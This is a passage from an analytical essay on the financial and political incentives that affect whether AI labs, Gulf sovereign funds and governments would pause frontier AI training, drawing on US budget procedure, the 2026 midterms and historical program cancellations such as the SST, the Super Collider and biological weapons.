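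The counterargument is that these states want AI industries of their own. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, describes large state-backed projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* finds that the region's funds play a growing role at home. A fund that is supposed to build up a national industry has a reason to dislike delays that a purely financial investor doesn't have.

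MGX has a particular reason to oppose a joint pause, because it owns shares in three competing labs and could lose more if all of them paused than if only one did. Its data centre companies could also lose more from a joint pause. WAM expects their contracted capacity to exceed eight gigawatts by the end of 2026.

MGX's investments suggest that it tolerates short delays. It joined Anthropic's May round while the company was holding back Mythos, and said the money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". It bought more shares in November, after the prospectus disclosed a delay in training. In October, it was also discussing a large investment in OpenAI, which had recently paused training twice and shelved a model.

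This counts against the idea that Gulf investors object to any delay, but it isn't evidence that state funds are more patient than other investors, because plenty of private American investors did the same. Neither MGX nor Qatar's fund has had to respond to a pause long enough to leave its data centres empty.

### The war and the funds' money

On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel attacked Iran, which then attacked its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, so the Gulf states had trouble selling their oil just as they needed money for repairs and defence.

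Most of the funds didn't cut back, though many people had expected them to. The region's five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, faster than their average over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf bosses optimistic over post-war rebound*. Only Qatar's fund slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter, The National reports. In October, months after a peace deal, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) predicted one of the funds' most active years ever.

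Gulf finances also showed signs of strain. According to another headline alongside 卜's article, from late May, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of US shares. Hindustan Times' *War will drain the Gulf’s $6trn treasure chest* estimates that Iran destroyed $25 billion of oil and gas infrastructure, and notes that governments have drawn on their sovereign funds in earlier emergencies. During the pandemic, Abu Dhabi and Kuwait each withdrew about $25 billion, or 3% to 4% of the fund they drew on.

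If all the Gulf states withdrew 4% of their funds' savings at once, they would take out about $228 billion, roughly two years of new investments at the pace of early 2026. A withdrawal that is small relative to the funds' savings could therefore leave very little money for AI companies. The funds' AI investments would also be hard to sell quickly, although MGX's stake in Anthropic has become easier to sell since the listing.

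A lab that relies on a few very large investors can lose one for reasons unrelated to AI, which would leave it with less money to cover its costs during a slowdown.

### When the shareholder is a government

An ordinary investor who dislikes a pause can sell its shares or refuse to buy more. Sheikh Tahnoon has more options, because he chairs both G42 and MGX and advises the UAE on national security. If OpenAI wanted to delay a project in Abu Dhabi, it might have to deal with him as an investor, a builder and a representative of the host state. The company would have reason to consider all three relationships even if he made no threats.

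The US government has also started buying shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The Defense Department had also agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths. Neither company trains frontier models. But Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund in June 2026, and such a fund could end up owning shares in labs that do.

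Suppose the government owned 10% of the imaginary lab worth $1.2 trillion. A six-month pause would cost the government about $33 billion if the lab paused alone, compared with about $5 billion if the labs paused together. The government would therefore have a financial reason to prefer rules that covered every lab and to hesitate before ordering just one to stop. The shares would add little to its power over the lab, because Congress can already pass a law that stops training.

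## How budgets and elections keep state AI programs going

Instead of investors, a state AI program needs officials who request money, legislators who grant it and, in a democracy, voters who keep those legislators in office. The United States relies on private labs for nearly all of its most capable models, so its politicians also have reason to worry about AI companies' share prices.

### How money reaches an American program

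Federal money goes through four steps each year. The Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, shows how slow they can be:

1. Request: the president tells Congress what each department wants. Trump sent an outline on 3 April 2026, and the Pentagon followed with details on 21 April.
2. Authorization: the armed services committees write a law that permits programs and recommends amounts for them. The House passed its version on 22 July.
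3. Appropriation: the appropriations committees write a separate law that grants the money, usually for one year. The House committee finished its draft on 26 June.
4. Spending: the department signs contracts, which commit the money, and pays as the work is done.

Congress had passed neither law by 3 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that lets departments keep spending at about last year's rate but generally forbids them to start anything new. Existing programs therefore continue when politicians can't agree, whereas a lab that can't agree terms with its investors gets no money from them. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year under a stopgap.

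Congress sometimes keeps a program going against the Pentagon's wishes. The Pentagon proposed to cut or end funding for the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, but the Senate Armed Services Committee authorized money to buy it, and House appropriators included money for it in their own bill.

### Why programs are hard to stop once they start

A department generally loses money that it doesn't commit in time, and legislators may take unspent money as a sign that it needs less next year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) that US agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week, and that the computing projects they bought then got much lower quality ratings. There was no such drop at the Justice Department, which can carry over some unspent money for computing. An official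 who pauses an AI project in July for safety reasons therefore risks losing its money when the fiscal year ends in September. The risk is smaller for Pentagon research and equipment, because Congress usually allows two years to commit research money and three for most equipment.

Officials can also win approval by asking for little money at first. Suppose a program will cost $20 billion and be worth $15 billion. Congress should reject it, but officials ask for only $1 billion in the first year. Once they have spent $8 billion, finishing costs another $12 billion, which is less than the program is worth, so it makes sense to continue a program that should never have been started.

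Contractors help keep a program funded by spreading its work across congressional districts. Say a program costs taxpayers $10 million in each of the 435 districts, or $4.35 billion altogether. If 218 districts each get contracts worth $12 million to them, a majority of the House gains by voting for the program, even though the contracts are worth only $2.6 billion in total. Work on an AI program is harder to spread than work on an aircraft, because much of the money goes on chips from a few companies and a finished data centre employs few people.

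Together these incentives produce program momentum, meaning that a public program tends to continue because jobs, contracts and careers depend on it.

### The bomber that came back

Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber on 30 June 1977. The Air Force had planned to buy 244, but the price had risen above $100 million each. Carter decided that old B-52s carrying new cruise missiles could do the job more cheaply.

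After Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber, Rockwell, the main contractor, kept flying the prototypes with federal research money until 1981. Its suppliers were spread over 48 states, as Nick Kotz describes in *Wild Blue Yonder* (1988), so legislators almost everywhere had local reasons to want the bomber back. In 1980 Congress told the Pentagon to have a new bomber in service by 1987. Ronald Reagan, who had attacked the cancellation during his campaign, ordered 100 improved B-1s in October 1981.

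The United States restarted the B-1 bomber partly because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and voters had elected Ronald Reagan, who wanted a much bigger military. The surviving aircraft and engineers also made restarting it quicker than designing a new bomber.

A government that paused an AI program could also restart it easily if it kept the staff and the machines. The machines would be less useful than Rockwell's prototypes, because chips bought four years earlier would be far behind the newest ones. The staff would matter more, but private labs would be trying to hire them.

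### Two theories about politicians and money

In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus argued that governments time economic policy to suit elections. Voters in his model remember recent conditions best, so a government stimulates the economy before an election and deals with the resulting inflation afterwards.

The same reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose voters give each year's economic growth half the weight of the following year's. A pause that cuts growth by half a percentage point for one year would then do eight times as much political damage in the fourth year of a president's term as in the first. The theory predicts that an American president would be least willing to slow AI in 2028, an election year, and most willing in 2029. But an accident would also do the most political damage shortly before an election, so a president who expected one might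 still slow AI in 2028.

The evidence for Nordhaus's cycle is mixed. In 2005 Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found that governments in new democracies ran larger deficits in election years, but they found no such pattern in established ones.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state firms that survived despite losing money. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he described them as having a soft budget constraint, meaning that their managers expected the state to cover losses through subsidies, tax relief or cheap loans. The managers therefore asked for as much investment as they could get and worried little about whether it would pay off. The theory predicts that state AI programs will build too much and be slow to close, because failure doesn't cut off their funding.

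Private labs face a harder financial constraint than state programs, unless they expect a government rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" borrowing for AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout. A lab that still believes the government would bail it out has less reason to be cautious in the contracts it signs.

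### What the US has asked for and approved

The largest AI request from the Department of War (the administration's second name for the Defense Department) is $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning mostly government-owned computers. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes regional computing centres, a "strategic training core" and smaller units that troops can move. In the same document, the department requests $2.9 billion for other AI projects and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them.

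Other sources give different totals for the same request. The Congressional Research Service counts $29.5 billion for the AI computers because it includes only equipment and research. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gives a combined $58.5 billion for AI and systems that link the armed forces' commands, and describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort. By comparison, Anthropic alone has $70.7 billion of computing bills due in the year to September 2027.

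Congress hasn't granted the $46 billion. The administration put all of it into a $350 billion package that it wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said this would give the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds", which would ease the pressure to spend by a deadline.

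But the package met resistance among Republicans. House Republicans offered $60 billion for defence in July, and the House adopted their plan by only two votes. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Senate hadn't voted on a plan by the midterms. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that by early December the package was close to failing and a government shutdown was possible on 11 December.

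Senate appropriators tried to save part of the requested spending with a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The bill adds $3 billion for drones and raises the regular budget of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, from $400 million to $9.4 billion.

The Pentagon predicts in its budget document that another $17.1 billion for Golden Dome will "create irreversible momentum" and "lock in progress". In October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised to pursue the $350 billion "regardless of what happens in the midterms", according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). The Pentagon has also begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Officers whose careers depend on the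 command will have reason to defend it even before Congress pays for its equipment. The planned AI computers have little momentum for now, however, and a continuing resolution wouldn't pay for them without a special exemption.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is much smaller. Trump ordered it in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one AI platform for scientists, aiming to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The department announced more than $320 million for it that December. It also signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 17 national laboratories already have staff, buildings and loyal legislators, so the mission may last longer than expected from its budget.

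### China's targets and the officials who must meet them

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they set public targets that lower officials have to meet. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers the spread of AI through the economy, not the training of more capable models, so a pause in frontier training wouldn't necessarily keep officials from meeting its targets.

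Much of the money comes through guidance funds, in which the state invests alongside private investors to steer their money towards an industry. China set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Local governments also have many funds.

In January 2025 the State Council told officials not to judge these funds only by the profit or loss of one project or one year. That is sensible for risky investments, most of which fail. It also softens the budget constraint, because managers can support a weak project for longer before anyone holds them responsible.

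Local officials in China may also build AI projects to win promotion. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012. They found that connections to party leaders helped officials rise in the Central Committee, but they found no evidence that growth did. Either way, officials who want promotion have a reason to build projects the leadership praises.

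In July 2025 Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The central government probably finds local enthusiasm hard to control if the country's most powerful politician has to raise this in public. But he was objecting to waste, and gave no sign of wanting China's best labs to slow down.

### Why American politicians want AI to keep growing

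AI investment has become a noticeable part of the American economy. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the economy but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Without them, output would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. As Furman pointed out, these figures overstate how much growth a pause would remove, because without the boom interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

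Many households own AI shares through pensions and index funds. Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. The richest tenth of households own close to nine tenths of the shares and would bear most of the losses, so most voters would notice a crash mainly if they lost their jobs because of it.

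Politicians saw an example of this on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, puts the loss at $3 trillion and links it to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centre construction. People typically spend about three cents less a year for each dollar their shares lose. If American households had borne the whole loss and share prices had stayed down, spending would have dropped by about $90 billion a year, or 0.3% of the economy.

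The election may not have caused the fall, though. Investors knew the main results on Wednesday, when shares rose strongly, and sold on Thursday. Hindustan Times' *US stocks tumble as Nasdaq, Dow, S&P 500 fall* reports that the chip maker Qualcomm had also published a disappointing forecast.

Rivalry with China adds to the pressure, because a politician who supports a slowdown can expect opponents to call it a gift to Beijing. In late September Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

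AI companies and their investors also pay for campaigns. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million. Both pairs gave mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Some AI money supported stricter rules instead. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour regulation. Its rival Leading the Future, which Andreessen and other investors fund, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

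### Why voters might reward a slowdown

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, and large majorities don't want a data centre nearby. The most recent figures come from NDTV Profit, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Two polls from 2025 covered jobs and the trade-off between rules and speed.

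| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Whether AI will do society more harm or good | Two thirds said harm |
| CBS exit poll, November 2026 | Thousands of midterm voters | Whether they would accept a data centre in their community | Big majorities opposed it, including most Republicans |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | The American public | The same | 75% opposed it |
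| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 adults | Whether they worry that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | 71% did |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 adults | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible | 80% chose rules, 9% speed |

The Gallup poll is the most relevant to a pause because respondents had to choose. But Gallup offered them rules that might slow development, which is far short of stopping it, and didn't ask what they would give up in wages, savings or the race with China. A person who opposes a data centre may only dislike the noise or fear higher electricity bills. The polls show that politicians could slow AI without offending most voters, but they don't show that many people would vote for a candidate for doing so.

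### What the 2026 midterms showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Several Democratic candidates made data centres a large part of their campaigns, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas. Hinojosa promised an immediate statewide halt to new data centre approvals and construction.

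In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a national moratorium on data centres. They write for More Perfect Union, an outlet that campaigns against the industry. Even if their count is right, those winners would hold only about 9% of the seats in Congress, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

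It is hard to say how many votes the issue of data centres changed. The AP Voter Poll asked about 80,000 people in all 50 states, and most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About four in ten used their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Democrats would probably have done well even without the data centre issue. CBS News found that it was a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important one.

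Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because each dealt only with data centres. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days, and state laws often protect projects that already have approval. The New Republic's headline that all ten states involved voted to ban data centres is an exaggeration. Opponents had organised in the places that voted, so those places don't represent the whole country.

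A limit on construction also wouldn't stop labs from training in the data centres they already have, which National Law Review expects to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. A moratorium might even give a company with plenty of computing power an advantage over newer rivals. Over several years, though, a shortage of sites and electricity would slow every company.

The AI industry may have hoped for more from its campaign money. Leading the Future's side won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side AI and crypto groups supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Her figures combine the two industries, so they don't show how AI money did by itself.

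Campaign spending may have more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Other state legislators may remember his defeat when they consider writing a similar law.

### Its own computers or somebody else's labs

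If Congress never pays for the Pentagon's $46 billion of computers, the Treasury keeps the money, and mainly the contractors and officials who expected the work lose out. A stop order to OpenAI and Anthropic would affect government finances differently, because private investors pay for the labs and governments tax the proceeds.

If Anthropic's employees alone sold $60 billion of shares, almost all of it profit, a 23.8% federal tax would raise about $14.3 billion. If they all lived in California and paid its top rate of 13.3%, the state would collect another $8 billion. A pause that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the two governments about $2.2 billion in total. The federal government could easily borrow to cover its part of the loss, but California has to balance its budget. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office attributed much of California's recent growth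 in income tax revenue to enthusiasm for AI shares, and warned that this might not last.

A government that relies on private labs therefore shares some of their investors' interests. It gains when investors expect AI to grow and loses when they sell, whether or not it has its own program. The two kinds of dependence also overlap. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and government-owned computers would still mostly use chips and models made by others.

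The Pentagon's request would make the government even more like an investor. It includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which could buy stakes in makers of AI hardware, among other things. The fund would reinvest its returns, so if it succeeded, it could keep going without further appropriations from Congress.

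## Whether governments are freer to stop than companies

A government that pauses an AI program doesn't have to win back investors afterwards. It can keep paying staff and suppliers out of taxes, or borrow if taxes fall short. It can also pass a law that stops every lab in the country at once, so none gains by carrying on. If money and competition keep companies from pausing, a government should find it much easier to stop than OpenAI would.

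The opposite view is that governments stop less readily. Investors eventually stop funding a company that keeps failing, but a state program can fail for years because it doesn't have to earn money. Officials who fear a rival country will also accept losses that shareholders would not. If the program is secret, most of the people who might object to it don't know about it.

Four American decisions help test these views. Congress cancelled a supersonic airliner in 1971 and a particle collider in 1993, both against the president's wishes. Presidents made the other two decisions, continuing work on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat and giving up biological weapons in 1969.

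### An airliner and a particle collider

In June 1963 John F. Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner, largely because Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union was working on a rival. The research institute whose market estimates he used had found "no economic justification" for such an aircraft. Kennedy named three problems that could justify changing or ending the project: technical failure, poor economics and sonic booms the public wouldn't tolerate. The project had all three by 1969, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974).

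Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the US supersonic airliner project when he took office. One panel told him that the threat from Concorde, the original reason for the project, wasn't materialising. A separate group of outside experts recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the project anyway, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport, and his officials tried to keep both reviews confidential.

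The conditions Kennedy set in advance didn't make a later president stop. Anthropic's old pledge to pause had a similar weakness, because the company could rewrite the pledge as it approached the thresholds.

Congress ended the project after opponents turned it into a national issue. William Shurcliff, who worked at a physics laboratory, ran a league against sonic booms from his home in the evenings. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states would get, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. An aide to one of the project's main Senate supporters later said that trading votes works only while the public isn't paying attention.

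Even then, Congress took months to end the project. The Senate voted 52 to 41 against the money in December 1970, but negotiators from the two chambers restored it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). The Senate blocked that deal, and Congress then agreed to fund the aircraft until March while it prepared to vote again. That month the House rejected further funding by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, despite Nixon's personal lobbying, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reports. In May the Senate refused to revive the project.

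The US government had spent nearly $1 billion over eight years on a supersonic airliner that private investors would probably never have funded, which supports the view that public money lets a weak program survive. But Congress stopped the program while Concorde and its Soviet rival were still going ahead, and the United States lost little by it, since Concorde sold to only two airlines. The government also banned commercial aircraft from making sonic booms over US land, which reduced what Concorde could earn by flying there. A government that stops can sometimes make it less profitable for foreign rivals to continue, which an AI lab cannot do.

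The Superconducting Super Collider was meant to smash protons together in a 54-mile tunnel in Texas. The House voted 282 to 143 to end it on 19 October 1993, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993). The Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993) reports that the Senate agreed and Bill Clinton signed the bill, but called the decision "a serious loss" to science. The project had cost about $2 billion and was one-fifth complete.

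The expected price of the Superconducting Super Collider had risen from a little over $4 billion to about $11 billion, and finishing it would have cost another $9 billion. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), written a week after the vote to cancel it, also blames pressure to cut the deficit, poor bookkeeping and a lack of foreign money. Of the 113 newly elected members who voted, 81 voted against the collider. The space station, which had many of the same problems but supported more jobs in more places, survived.

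The end of the Cold War also mattered. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, emphasizes how it changed the priorities of American science policy and increased pressure to reduce deficits. The remaining competitor was the Large Hadron Collider, planned by CERN, a laboratory run by friendly European countries. American physicists later joined that project and shared in its discovery of the Higgs boson, according to APS's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*. A country that drops out of a particle physics race can still use the winner's results, but a country that stops developing AI might not expect China to share an advanced military system.

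Cancelling the collider also took time and money. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993) reports that the House had to reject the project three times in 16 months, and that the $640 million meant for that year's construction went toward closing it down. The government could easily afford this. The roughly 10,000 people working on the collider had more to lose, but they were too few to save it.

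### The atomic bomb and biological weapons

Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the atomic bomb in December 1942, when American scientists feared that Germany might build one first. The work, known as the Manhattan Project, eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Fear of a German bomb faded well before the Manhattan Project ended. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German program was making no real progress, though General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the evidence was too weak to rely on. In November 1944 the scientific leader of an Allied mission in Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, based on captured documents and laboratories.

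Two weeks before Germany surrendered in May 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told the new president, Harry Truman, that the bomb would probably be ready within four months. He also told Truman that no other country could reach the same position for some years (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). Truman ordered the work to continue, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Manhattan Project*.

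The United States didn't pause its bomb project despite a lead of several years, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that a government will slow down once it is safely ahead. The country was still fighting Japan, though, and the bomb had never been meant only for Germany. Arjun Makhijani cites minutes from 1943 in which the project's planners already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. In April 1945, Groves told Stimson that building the bomb would shorten the war and that the country would be safer if it kept its lead (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945).

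The project was also nearly finished when Germany surrendered. The government had already built the factories and spent most of the money, so stopping would have saved little. With the collider, four fifths of the work remained. The two decisions may therefore have differed partly because of how much was left to pay, rather than because one project was a weapon.

Almost nobody in Congress knew enough to refuse money for the bomb. In 1944 legislators authorised $800 million for it in a clause that only eight of them understood, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Albert Engel, who sat on the House Appropriations Committee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned what the War Department was spending its money on, according to a memo archived by the research institute IEER (1945). By contrast, opponents of the airliner had Kennedy's published targets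 and one of Nixon's two reviews, which the congressman Henry Reuss had managed to get released.

The Manhattan Project's scientists had no shares to protect, yet only one is known to have left Los Alamos, its main laboratory, because the German threat had gone. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that those who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Staff at a modern AI lab would probably have some of the same motives even without shares.

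By contrast, Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely on 25 November 1969 and limited the program to research on defences, such as vaccines. The government had been developing these weapons since the Second World War. It usually counted spending on them together with spending on chemical weapons, so their cost is hard to separate, but it was far below that of the atomic bomb.

Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, even though the Soviet Union had them too. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes the policy review behind the decision. Biological weapons act slowly and are hard to control, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. American research might also show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The heads of the armed forces wanted to keep the option open, but Nixon overruled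 them. Public anger over chemical weapons tests, one of which had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, helped bring the issue to his attention.

In the same order, Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter other countries and to retaliate if that failed, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. He stopped where he thought the country had a better weapon, much as Johnson & Johnson could recall its capsules because it had tablets to sell.

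More than 100 countries eventually joined a treaty banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972. The United States had already ended its weapons program on its own, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The Soviet program had no investors, and its secrecy protected it from voters and foreign inspectors.

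### Company and state side by side

In these cases, public money changed who could stop a program but did not determine whether it stopped. Any investor can refuse to fund a lab without asking the others, while opponents of a public program usually need a majority in Congress or the president's agreement to end it. The table compares a standalone lab with an AI program run by the US government.

| | Standalone lab | State program |
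|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Customers, investors and lenders | Taxes and government borrowing |
| How often it must be renewed | Customers can leave at any time. OpenAI needs new investors every year or so, and Anthropic could go for several years without any | Usually every year, though some research and equipment money lasts for two or three |
| Who can refuse it | Each customer, investor or lender | Congress, or the president by veto |
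| What happens on refusal | The lab looks for other investors, accepts a lower price or buys fewer chips. If everyone refuses, it fails | If politicians merely disagree, a stopgap usually continues the money. If they vote to end the program, it closes and the government pays off the contractors |
| How fast a pause begins to hurt | Shares can fall the same day, and sales within about three months. Cash may last a year or more | Mostly at the next budget. Contractors may lose work sooner |
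| Would a rival's restraint ease the pressure? | Yes, because falling behind is most of the cost | Yes for a military program, if officials can check that the rival has stopped. Much less for a project in trouble over its price |

### A one-year halt to frontier training

Suppose a lab stops frontier training for a year while its rivals continue, and its sales stay flat. On the earlier estimates, OpenAI would burn about $95 billion and have perhaps $5 billion left. Anthropic would burn about $18 billion of its $249 billion, or $58 billion if its sales halved, so it could afford to stop in either case.

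AI companies' shareholders would lose much more. The imaginary lab used earlier was worth 1,200 with a 40% chance of leading, and pausing alone for six months cut that chance to 25%. If pausing alone for a year cuts it to 10%, the lab is worth about 574, or 52% less. If all its rivals stop for the same year, its value falls by only about 9%.

Suppose a government laboratory spends $20 billion a year, including $5 billion on frontier training, and its director stops the training in January. The laboratory has no share price to fall and doesn't have to raise money. In October, Congress might pass a stopgap bill that keeps funding the laboratory at last year's rate, whether or not it is training. Or it might decide that the laboratory doesn't need the $5 billion and cut its budget by a quarter. That risk gives the director a reason to keep training, but a founder with billions of dollars in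 shares has a stronger one.

The United States could order every American lab to stop for a year, so that none would fall behind another. The government could also cover the cash that OpenAI and Anthropic would burn during that year, about $113 billion if their sales stayed flat. It could afford this, since the amount is less than a tenth of what it borrows in a normal year, though voters might resent paying companies to do less.

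A US government order to pause wouldn't stop Chinese labs. Amodei thinks American labs rarely lead them by more than six to 12 months, so a one-year halt could use up the whole lead. A government can make all the labs within its borders pause together, but it then risks falling behind other countries, as a lab that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors. It has more ways to respond than a lab, since it can restrict chip exports or negotiate a treaty. It also faces a greater danger than a lab's loss of customers, because it might lose a war.

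### What the answer turns on

These cases suggest that governments can stop a program quite easily when they see it as a purchase, but much less easily when they see it as protection against an enemy. The airliner began as a national prestige project and lost its support after people began judging it by its cost and noise. If legislators saw frontier AI mainly as an expensive product that harms the public, they could probably end public spending on it.

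Governments can still give up a technology they consider a matter of security. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he thought they added almost nothing to the country's defences. Officials are unlikely to reach that conclusion about frontier AI, which the Pentagon wants for planning, cyber operations and drones. But they might reach it about a particular system, such as a model that its own operators couldn't control, because a weapon that may harm the country using it has little value in a race.

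Secrecy matters almost as much. Presidents continued the airliner in 1969 and the bomb in 1944–45 after the foreign threat that had started each project began to fade. Congress later stopped the airliner, but it couldn't have stopped the bomb without knowing about it. AI companies sell their models to the public, so a government can't hide the whole field, though it could hide a military training program or the results of tests on its models.

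Four cases can't show how often any of this happens, especially since all are American and three are famous because somebody stopped. Historians could test this better by listing the large programs that governments began in response to a foreign rival, then checking what happened when the rival fell behind or gave up. They would need to compare programs with a similar share of their cost left to pay, or the atomic bomb program would look harder to stop than it was.

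For AI, the most useful evidence would be how American officials reacted to reliable news that China had slowed down. If fear of China keeps them from supporting a pause, many should change their minds. If they still opposed one, concern about jobs, contracts and share prices would better explain their position. Records of what officials said in private would also help, because a politician who mainly wants to protect the stock market has good reason to talk about China in public.
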